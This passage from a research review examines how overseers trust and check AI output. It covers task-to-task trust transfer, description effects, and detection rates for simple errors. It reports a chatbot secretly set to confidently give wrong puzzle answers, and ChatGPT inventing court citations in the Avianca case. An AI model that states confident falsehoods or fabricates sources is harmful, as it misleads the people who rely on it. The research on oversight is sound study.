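The view explains less about why overseers leave some outputs unopened. They usually do so by choice, depending on how many errors they expect to find. There is also direct evidence that expectations affect how carefully people look at what they do open. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, gave two groups the same search task and changed one detail of the instructions. They told one group that each display could contain one or two targets, and let the other group think that some might contain none. *Self-Generated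 Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* summarises the effect of such a change: people who thought there might be nothing to find searched for less time, found fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms.

Other studies disagree about how much such information matters. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that Trueblood and colleagues produced a prevalence effect in both novices and experts just by telling them how common the targets would be. Lau and Huang told people that targets would appear either 50% or 10% of the time, whether or not this was true. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* reports that the error rate followed the true frequency, not the stated one, though participants may not have believed what they were told. Another possible reason, offered in *Understanding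 the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, is that people form their own estimate from direct experience and indirect information cannot override it.

If direct experience eventually outweighs what people are told, a headline should matter most to new overseers and to those who see too few errors to form their own estimate. But in all these studies, the researchers told people something about the targets. A report that a model has solved a research problem contains no information about wrong invoices. It could make an overseer less attentive only if the overseer first concluded from it that wrong invoices were rare.

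### An experiment to separate belief from attention

Researchers could test this by combining the two tests proposed earlier. People would read either a report of a solved research problem or an unrelated news story, estimate the system's error rate, and then check 1,000 invoice totals with ten planted errors. Everyone would check the same totals, so the system's reliability would not vary. To separate belief from attention, the researchers would also give some people in each group a second job, such as answering messages, and compare the effect of the report at each workload. Nobody would learn during the session whether they had missed anything.

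Besides counting the invoices opened and the errors reported, the researchers could time each check. Soon after someone missed an error, they could also ask what that person had seen, as Reichenbach and colleagues did, to distinguish people who hadn't looked from people who had looked without taking in what they saw.

If inattention is the whole explanation, the messages should reduce the number of errors people catch, and the report should have no effect on that number, even if it leads people to expect fewer errors. If belief matters, people who read the report should expect fewer errors and therefore open fewer invoices or catch fewer of the errors in those they open. A third possibility is that the report matters only to people who are answering messages, because they have too much to do and must decide what to neglect. An experiment that gave everyone the same workload could not detect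 this.

Another group could read the report and also learn that ten of the 1,000 totals were wrong. If the report works by changing how many errors people expect, its effect should largely disappear in this group. If the effect remained, the report would be influencing people in some other way, perhaps through a halo effect that made wrong totals look right.

The experiment would need many participants, because each would see only ten errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 70% to 60%, the researchers would need about 350 opportunities to catch an error in each group. That means 36 people per group if every miss is independent, and perhaps twice as many if some people are much more careless than others. Detecting a fall of five points would take about four times as many people, so a small study that found no effect would not settle the question.

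## Whether trust earned on one task passes to an unrelated one

Reading that a model has proved a theorem can lead an overseer to check fewer invoices only if trust in the model's mathematics carries over to its clerical work. The view that hard successes inflate trust depends on this. The view that simple mistakes repel users depends on distrust carrying over, since a person who sees a model miscount mugs has to start doubting it on invoices. If people judged each task separately, headlines would not change how much they check routine work, and inattention would better explain the errors they miss.

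### From one task to the next

The most direct test is in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 US adults work with one AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering everyday questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was correct on 30% of the sentences, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of every task, and the order of the tasks was random.

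Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next answer right. In each round, they answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and the assistant's, and gave a new estimate. When the last estimate on one task was 10 points higher, the first estimate on the next was 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. If people judged each task separately, these estimates would not be related.

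Some of this link probably reflects differences between people. Someone who is optimistic about AI may give high estimates whatever they have just seen. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation gave first estimates about 8 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, 10 extra points on one task predicted only 0.4 extra points on the next, which could easily be due to chance.

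However, that comparison is biased towards finding no carry-over. It used only two estimates from each person, one at the start of the second task and one at the start of the third. Someone who started the second task with an unusually high estimate would tend to finish it with a high one too, then start the third nearer their usual level. This drop would hide some real carry-over.

The assistant's actual performance gives a cleaner test, because the tasks came in random order and their order was therefore unrelated to how optimistic people were. Trust did pass between tasks, but only weakly. People who had just seen the assistant get 90% right began the next task with an estimate about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% right.

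A shift of that size would change behaviour only slightly. In these data, an estimate 10 points higher was associated with about 20% higher odds of letting the assistant answer. If the belief caused the choice, a 5-point increase would raise a 50% chance of letting the assistant answer to about 52%.

The effect on someone overseeing simple tasks is harder to estimate, because an expected error rate of 2% can't fall by 5 points. One alternative is to assume that the odds of an error fall by the same proportion. Moving from 60% to 65% confidence cuts those odds by about a fifth, which would take an expected error rate of 2% to about 1.6%. In the earlier example, a $3 check catches 80% of errors and saves $250 for each one caught, so checking is worth its cost at any error rate above 1.5%. That overseer would keep checking, though one who started closer to the threshold might stop.

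Kelly, Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern with trivia questions. After the first round of results, participants with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates of its performance by similar amounts for all four topics. Their estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low, so disappointment about other topics made these estimates less accurate.

### How slowly people correct a borrowed belief

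A mistaken starting belief does little harm if people soon correct it. To judge how quickly they should, Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each task what they would believe if the next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. The replies reveal how firmly each person held the starting belief. The researchers expressed this as n₀, the number of past answers that would justify the same firmness. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should then change after the t-th answer by

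(f − m) / (n₀ + t),

where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the estimate that the rule gave before that answer.

Under the rule, someone who starts at 70% with an n₀ of 9 should drop by 0.7/10, or 7 points, after one wrong answer. Participants moved only about 52% as far, so this person would drop by about 3.6 points.

Suppose the same person starts the sentence task expecting 70% accuracy because the previous task went well. The assistant then gets three of the ten sentences right. Bayes' rule gives a final estimate of (0.7 × 9 + 3)/19, or 49%. A person who makes only 52% of each Bayesian update ends at 59%, nearly twice the true rate of 30%.

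These participants learned the right answer after every round, and overseers who seldom find out would probably correct themselves even more slowly. But the benchmark for the participants' learning depends on people's guesses about their own reactions. They may have overestimated how much one answer would change their minds, so they were not necessarily slow to learn.

### How much carry-over is reasonable

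Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational because, they argue, a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task. This standard is too strict. A model that beats others on one benchmark usually beats them on the next, so its performance on one task is some evidence of how it will do on another.

If accuracy varies equally among systems on two tasks, and the correlation between them is r, the best linear prediction for the second task rises by r points for every point on the first, so a rise of 3 or 4 points for every 10 would be right if the correlation were 0.3 or 0.4. The strong general factor described earlier implies that many pairs of benchmarks are more strongly correlated than that, although some are barely correlated.

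In the experiment, carrying trust over from one task to the next misled people. An assistant that had been right 30% of the time on one task was right 60% or 90% of the time on the next, an average of 75%. One that had been right 90% of the time averaged 45% on the next. Participants would have done best to expect less after a good performance, but they had no way of knowing this. They carried their trust over, a habit that suits most AI systems but not the one the researchers had built.

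An overseer might make the same mistake with a real system whose abilities are uneven. The experiment can't show how likely this is when the overseer has read about an impressive benchmark result, because participants watched the assistant work and read nothing about its achievements. The three tasks differed in how often the assistant succeeded, and the researchers did not choose them to compare tasks people find hard with tasks they find easy.

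### What one answer tells people about another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, covered many more tasks but showed people much less of the system's work. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

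For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore began to favour pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates, so the full collection overstates how often people generalise.

This seems to conflict with the carry-over between grammar, travel and pictures, but the amount of evidence may explain the difference. In the carry-over experiment, people saw ten answers, and six more right answers raised their next estimate by about 5 points. At that rate, one right answer would raise the estimate by less than a point, and a person who thinks in round numbers would report no change. A solved research problem is also a single success, but it is far more striking than a correct exam answer.

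Mistakes changed people's minds more often than successes did. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text of two questions whether seeing the answer to one would change someone's belief about the other. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose many of BERT's training pairs because they seemed likely to change beliefs. The gap still fits the view that simple mistakes repel users. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect anyone's confidence about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to affect it.

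A few of the examples fit the view that success on hard questions inflates trust. People who saw a model correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem. Others who saw it correctly answer a question about David Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could tell which of two short stories described something clearly wrong. In both cases, Meta's Llama-2 (70B) got the first question right and the second one wrong.

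Vafa and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. The economics question also involved some arithmetic, which makes it an imperfect example of trust passing to an unrelated task. The survey data are public, so other researchers could test this more directly. They could sort the pairs by how hard people find each question, then count how often success on a hard question raised confidence about an easy, unrelated one.

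The researchers also compared predictions about language models with predictions about people, using chemistry and logic questions. When participants were confident of a correct answer, they were right more often about people than about models. Their way of generalising seems to work better for people than for AI systems, as we would expect from Dreyfuss and Raux's account.

### How a better model can do worse

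Misplaced trust can reverse the ranking of two models. Vafa and colleagues describe two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can answer nothing else. The second has also mastered multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

A user works out that the first model can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. The same user sees the second model succeed at advanced calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. The table shows the result if the second model receives equal numbers of each.

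| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| What the user gives it | Arithmetic only | All three |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

In general, a model's accuracy in use is

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f),

where h(x | f) is the share of the work given to model f that consists of question x, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers that question correctly and 0 if it does not. An ordinary benchmark holds the mixture of questions fixed, so a model that is at least as good on every question can never score lower. Once people choose the questions, h depends on what they believe about the model.

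A short proof shows that this can reverse the ranking of two models. If users ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the better model's accuracy in use is 0% and the weaker model's is 100%. This works for any two models, provided that the better one makes some mistake and the weaker one gets something right. But the users in the proof are invented, and real people may never behave like them.

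Lower accuracy also doesn't always mean a worse outcome. Suppose the calculus example has 100 questions of each kind. The first model gives 100 right answers and leaves the other 200 questions for people. The second answers all 300, getting 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $c, the second model is worth less only when 200 − 100c is below 100, that is, when a wrong answer costs more than a right one is worth. An overseer who catches some of the wrong answers lowers their cost.

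To see whether real models showed this pattern, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs would match their results. If b is the believed chance of success on a question, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score before averaging is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

The weight α reflects how confident a user must be before relying on the model. It is 1 for someone who needs 50% confidence and 99 for someone who needs 99%. The researchers then rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1.

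At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, followed by GPT-3.5 with 0.528. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

A gap of 0.013 is weak support for that conclusion. It comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with a difference of only one or two percentage points.

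At that threshold, the rescaled score also hardly depends on how many mistakes a model makes. GPT-4's users could have been slightly more overconfident about each failure while encountering fewer failures. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The calculus example will stay relevant longer because it applies to any system that can do something hard and fail at something easier.

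### When one part of a system fails

Researchers have asked whether people who operate several automatic devices, such as those in a cockpit, judge each device by its own record (*component-specific trust*) or judge them all together (*system-wide trust*). The same question can be asked about an AI product that proves theorems and reads invoices. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car's adaptive cruise control. If the cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in that feature, while a driver with system-wide trust also starts to doubt the car's other systems.

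Keller and Rice's *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009) tested whether people trust each automated aid separately or the system as a whole. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment. Participants operated a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. An unreliable aid lowered people's trust in a reliable one beside it. Later experiments found the same effect with four gauges and with eight. With eight gauges, the effect was stronger when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed faults.

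An overseer who judges several devices together could badly overrate the weakest one. Suppose that seven aids are perfect and one is right 70% of the time. Someone who gave all eight the same average rating would put each at about 96%, underrating the seven good aids by 4 points and overrating the bad one by 26. Similarly, an overseer with one overall impression of a model that is good at nearly everything would be badly wrong only about its rare weakness, such as counting mugs. But the results that Rice and colleagues describe are about reliable aids losing trust, so they don't show whether a weak aid gains any.

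Rice and colleagues' own studies also concern lost trust. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight and rate their trust in five automated devices. Those who imagined that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake trusted the masks less, and they also had less trust in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screen. A second study, in which 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, had a similar result. The only characteristic that predicted who lost more trust was how negatively people felt about automation failures.

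That spread of distrust may be sensible. An airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear, and participants had no other information. People may reason the same way about an AI developer, whose training methods affect everything a model does. Rice and colleagues consider system-wide trust a robust finding, but six years later Lopez et al. still called the question unresolved.

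Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. If distrust spreads more readily than trust, as these results and BERT's predictions suggest, a widely reported blunder could change how people check invoices more than a widely reported proof would.

### A robot in a new workplace

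Trust in a machine does not always carry over to a new task. Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024), in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, used virtual reality to move a robot from a spaceship to a warehouse. In the first study, 26 people worked with the robot while it repaired damaged tubes on the spaceship, and 25 others never saw the spaceship. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the robot to do ten warehouse jobs, such as stacking boxes and welcoming delivery people. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.4 among those who had worked with the robot and 3.3 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

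The researchers then introduced 29 people to a faulty version of the robot, which misheard a command, failed to recognise a damaged tube, got its welder stuck and announced a repair that it had already finished. This group's median trust in the robot in the warehouse was 3.35, about the same as that of people who had not seen it work.

Fixing broken equipment was an exception. People who had seen the robot on the ship, whether or not it was faulty, trusted it more with this job than people who had not seen it. Law and colleagues suggest that they had simply learned that the robot had a welder, which was not obvious from looking at it. If so, they were applying what they knew about a particular skill to a job that needs the same skill.

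These studies could have missed a modest effect. With about 25 people in each group, an experiment reliably detects only large differences, of at least about 0.8 standard deviations. The faulty robot also recovered from each mistake within moments, and it made its mistakes during a tutorial, when people may expect some trouble.

Law and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people may assume whoever put a robot in a warehouse chose one that could do warehouse jobs. This would also apply to AI at work. An overseer might trust a model with invoices because the employer bought it for invoices, and pay little attention to its achievements in mathematics.

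In a third study, 52 people watched videos of the robot doing one warehouse job and then rated their trust in it on another. On average, trust was no higher when the two jobs seemed similar. The researchers attribute this to individual differences, since trust rose with similarity for 12 people, fell for 23 and did neither for 17. But each person rated only four pairs of jobs, and a correlation based on four points is mostly noise, so trust would appear to rise for some people and fall for others even if similarity made no difference to anyone.

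Earlier experiments by Soh and colleagues, which Law and colleagues summarise, had a clearer result. People who saw a robot succeed at a task trusted it more with similar and easier tasks. This is some of the best evidence that success on a harder task raises trust on an easier one, an effect Dreyfuss and Raux did not test. But the robot stayed in the same setting, so the easier tasks were still related to the harder ones. Someone who has seen a robot lift a heavy pan has good reason to trust it with a light one.

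### Hearing about a success instead of seeing it

People saw the machine perform in all of these experiments except the imagined flights and drives, but most overseers only hear about a headline result. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) tested whether what people hear about a system changes how they treat its output.

The researchers gave 42 students a practice job interview and later showed them ratings of how concise and how anxious their answers had been. The students believed the ratings came from an AI model, but trained human coders had produced them. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a "basic" model from 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta AI had built an "advanced" one, trained on 63 million news articles and then adjusted with more than 100 transcripts. Everyone had to pass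 a short quiz on the description before continuing.

The students also rated their own answers, some of them both before and after seeing the system's ratings. Those who had read about the advanced model gave ratings closer to the system's and moved further towards them when they changed their own. They agreed more with its written advice and were more willing to follow it. Yet their stated trust in the system was not significantly higher (p = 0.27).

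With 21 students in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference in trust. Still, the result suggests that a survey can miss an effect that shows up in behaviour. An overseer who had read an impressive report might honestly say their trust hadn't changed, yet defer to the model more often. In the earlier formula, this would lower d, the detection rate, even if the overseer opened as many outputs as before.

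The experiment differs from an overseer's situation in two ways. The description concerned the same system and the same job that the students then judged, so no trust had to pass to an unrelated task. Also, none of the ratings was plainly wrong. As in much halo-effect research, the judgements had no clear right answer. How anxious an answer sounds is partly a matter of opinion, and it is reasonable to defer to a better-trained model on such a question. The experiment does not show whether the same students would have accepted a wrong total from Meta AI.

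Reputation was also only one part of the description. The two versions differed in the developer, the algorithm, the training data and an explicit label of "basic" or "advanced", and the experiment can't separate their effects. If the label caused most of the difference, the name of a famous developer might have little effect by itself. The students were taking computer science courses, and Chu and colleagues suspect that technical details would have less influence on people who did not understand them. News that a model has solved a problem may need less explanation than a type of neural network.

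A headline result is less relevant to an overseer than either description was, because it concerns a different task. Stating the model's accuracy on the overseer's own kind of work would be far more useful, which is the idea behind showing accuracy for each task.

None of these experiments tested whether telling people that a system had solved a famous problem changes their trust in it on an unrelated simple task. Soh and colleagues found that success raised trust on easier tasks, but those tasks were in the same setting. Biswas and colleagues found that trust passed between unrelated tasks, but people had first watched the assistant give ten answers. Chu and colleagues found that an impressive description of a system changed how people responded to it, but they measured those responses on the task described.

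A headline about a model's success could have a smaller effect on trust in its simple work than any of these, because the overseer doesn't see the success firsthand and the tasks have little in common. The effect could also be larger, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more memorable than nine right answers about pictures, and an overseer who rarely checks the model's work would have little other evidence of its reliability.

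## Whether people who check language-model output catch simple errors

Trusting a model too much does harm only when it leads an overseer to accept a wrong output. If people nearly always noticed simple errors in the outputs they read, overtrusting overseers would miss them mainly in outputs they didn't read. But if people often miss simple errors even while reading, getting overseers to read more outputs won't be enough to catch them.

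### Three reasons for a miss

An overseer may miss an error by not checking for it, for example by reading an output only for style or glancing at a total without comparing it with the figures above. An overseer who does check may be unable to tell that the output is wrong, or may be able to tell but defer anyway because the system seems more likely to be right or because rejecting its answer would take more work.

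The earlier formula for missed errors can separate these reasons. Let q be the chance that the overseer checks a wrong output, a the chance that the check reveals the error, and b the chance that the overseer then rejects the output. With n outputs and an error rate of e, the number of errors that pass is

n × e × (1 − q × a × b).

Suppose a model's output contains 20 errors. The overseer has a 50% chance of checking each one, a 90% chance of recognizing an error they check, and a 90% chance of trusting their own judgment over the model's when they recognize one. On average, ten errors pass because the overseer didn't check, one because the overseer couldn't tell, and 0.9 because the overseer deferred to the model. More reading time might reduce the ten, but it would do little to help an overseer who doesn't know the subject recognize errors.

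Confidence in a system could lower q or b. It affects a less, because a depends mainly on what the overseer knows and how easy the error is to find. For a simple task, a should be close to 1, because an overseer who can do the task can redo it and compare the answers.

### Easy to do and easy to check

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models on tasks of varying difficulty and also studied how well people judge the answers. Their participants, mostly non-experts recruited online, saw outputs from all five kinds of task and every level of difficulty. They marked each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model had not really answered), or said they were unsure.

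The researchers looked for safe regions, where people seldom marked a wrong answer as correct. They found them only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. If people supervised well whatever they found easy, every kind of task would have had a safe region at its easy end. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that participants typically accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers. They were unsure about some of the rest, so they detected at most 60–90% of wrong answers.

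Zhou and colleagues attribute the safe regions to how easily people can verify sums and anagrams. About half of people would be expected to fail to unscramble "ngiotuq", but anyone who sees the answer "quoting" can check that the letters match. By contrast, someone who sees a wrong answer to "Which is the largest city within 27 km of Toronto?" needs to know the distances and populations to spot the error, so checking is about as hard as answering.

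A task can also be easy at every step but tedious to check. In one of the rearrangement tasks, the model had to shorten each keynote talk in a 13-line conference schedule by 15 minutes. To check the result, a person has to recalculate nearly every later time. A reader may skip this work if the schedule looks neat and the times seem plausible.

This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not vary ease of checking separately from the kind of task. Some of the easier rearrangements, such as picking out the domain of an email address, look as easy to verify as an anagram, yet rearrangement had no safe region. The city questions provide little evidence about simple tasks, because more than 90% of people would be expected to get the article's examples wrong.

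People did not reject more answers to harder questions, although the models made more mistakes on them. Zhou and colleagues think that people recognised the hard questions but didn't use this knowledge when judging the answers. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants expected ChatGPT to fail more often on hard questions. Together, the two results suggest that people can expect errors on hard questions and still not look for them.

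A model's explanations can make its answers harder to judge. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely it was that models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' internal confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong than people's judgements were. An overseer may mistake reading a fluent explanation for checking the answer.

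### Copying a number from a table

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the 2,784-person labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, reports how often participants caught some very simple errors. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure, supposedly found by an AI, for a particular year and "scope" (a category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity). Participants said whether the figure was correct.

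The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes language models had made in earlier work. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

| Mistake in the suggestion | How a person could find it | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A miscopied number, such as one with two digits confused | Look for the number in the table | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or scope | Read the row and column headings | about 77% |
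| A number that broke the rules for what counts | Apply the rules at the bottom of the screen | 31% |

Most people who missed the last kind of mistake probably didn't understand the accounting rules well enough to spot it. But people also missed 18% of the miscopied numbers, which anyone could have caught without that knowledge by comparing the suggestion with the table.

Each detection rate comes from very few tables, so an unusually confusing table could have affected it. Errors were also far more common than they would be in a good system's output. The prevalence effect suggests that people would catch a smaller share of errors if only 2% of the suggestions were wrong. But an accountant who has to sign the report would have more reason to look carefully than an online worker earning about £2.

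Beck and colleagues could not tell whether people who did not correct a miscopied number had failed to compare it or had noticed the error and accepted it anyway. Response times don't help distinguish the two, because people spent about as long on tables with wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on tables with right ones (55 seconds). The effect of extra effort described earlier suggests that some people noticed errors and accepted them, since a person who spots a mistake may mark the number as correct to avoid typing in the right one.

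Half of the participants knew that the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus of £0.75, but this did not improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that people may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach.

People caught miscopied numbers much less often than Papenmeier and colleagues' participants caught obviously wrong labels, which they did about 99% of the time. Those participants only had to read a sentence about pockets and a hood to see that "laptop" was wrong, while checking a number meant finding a cell in a table and comparing the digits. Most people can do both, but the second takes more work, so the gap supports the idea that ease of checking matters separately from ease of the task.

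### Wrong answers to short puzzles

People can also accept mistakes that take only seconds to check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

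In their first experiment, 359 people attempted seven such puzzles in a university laboratory, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot, a version of GPT-4o with hidden instructions. For each puzzle, the chatbot was randomly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, which it stated confidently. These participants chose whether to ask it and what answer to submit.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

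The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, access to it lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If access made no difference when they didn't consult it, the net loss was 14.3/52.8, or about 27 right answers per 100 consultations. As a rough estimate, then, about 27 of the 80 wrong answers people followed per 100 consultations replaced a right one, and most of the other 53 came from people who would have been wrong without help.

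Those 27 are the clearest sign of people missing errors they could have caught. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the experiment recorded only people's answers, and some may have doubted the chatbot but deferred to it anyway.

Most unaided attempts failed, so the puzzles are not simple tasks in the sense used here. But the results show that people sometimes don't check an answer even when checking it is easy. The faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy in two further experiments, one with time pressure and the other with payment and feedback for each item.

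### When people check and cannot tell

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes and giving them time to look may not help much if they lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with two studies that used difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants in both studies knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its answers were correct 75% of the time.

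The first study had 192 participants. For each of four questions, they gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Average accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the AI's initial answer.

Since the AI's initial answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, there were 192 errors to catch. Participants ended with the right answer in 72 of those cases, or 38%, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72, the AI switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. The researchers credited people's own questioning in 40 cases, about a fifth of the errors, where participants drew contradictions out of the AI, pieced the right answer together, or did both.

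Reading arguments for both answers did not reliably improve overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for people who did not read both). It did improve accuracy on the questions the AI had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer, so the arguments may have made them less willing to defer to it.

The second study gave people much more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, researched it online for about 20 minutes, and earned $17.50. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was no higher with the list (73%) than without it (74%). Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

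These people did check the answers, but they did no better than if they had accepted every one. Ten others researched the same questions without seeing an AI's answer and also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but a group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered scores.

Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think this was *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. An AI's answer usually contains several claims, and a person who confirms some of them may conclude that the rest are right too. An editor who verifies four dates in a summary, for example, may become less inclined to check the fifth and so miss a simple error.

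The freelancers' results do not mean that people would miss simple errors after 20 minutes of research. Checking Lojban is harder and takes longer than recounting four mugs, because someone who doesn't know the language has to consult a grammar guide and can misunderstand it. For simple tasks, being unable to tell whether the output is correct should be the least common of the three reasons, unless checking requires a source the overseer doesn't have.

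### Professionals at work

Experts, like online volunteers, follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

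The difference between the two groups suggests that knowledge protects people somewhat. It doesn't measure how often radiologists deferred against their own judgement, because the higher figures include ratings that were correct only because the radiologist followed a correct suggestion. To measure deferral, researchers need to know what each person would have concluded without the suggestion.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* recorded clinicians' answers before and after they saw an AI's suggestions about complex kidney cases. Clinicians with AI help included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, and those without it did so 37.2% of the time. Clinicians who saw the suggestions seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the clinicians seem to have missed more diagnoses by ignoring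 good advice than by accepting bad advice.

This is encouraging, but clinicians in the trial had few chances to be misled. If their mistakes and the model's were independent, a clinician would have been right and the model wrong in about 9% of cases (0.372 × 0.229). Even clinicians who always deferred to the model would therefore rarely have given up a right answer for a wrong one. On simple tasks, an overseer working alone would nearly always be right, so nearly every error by the model could mislead them.

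Neither of these experiments involved simple errors, and some researchers exclude such errors on purpose. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think harder before they accept AI-written plans for office work. The researchers planted errors that an AI might make by misreading the task or reasoning incompletely, rather than "overt or trivial mistakes". That choice suits a study of critical thinking, but it means the study did not measure how many trivial mistakes the same people would have caught.

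Records from real workplaces are also hard to interpret. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that when clinicians make few changes to an AI's draft, the draft may have been accurate or the clinicians may not have looked closely. Counting disagreements doesn't solve the problem. In one study the paper cites, AI and human staff each extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error caused nearly half of their disagreements. To measure how often staff catch the AI's errors, a hospital has to establish the right answer for each case independently.

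### A court filing with invented cases

In 2023, lawyers in a New York injury suit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions. One lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had gotten them from ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

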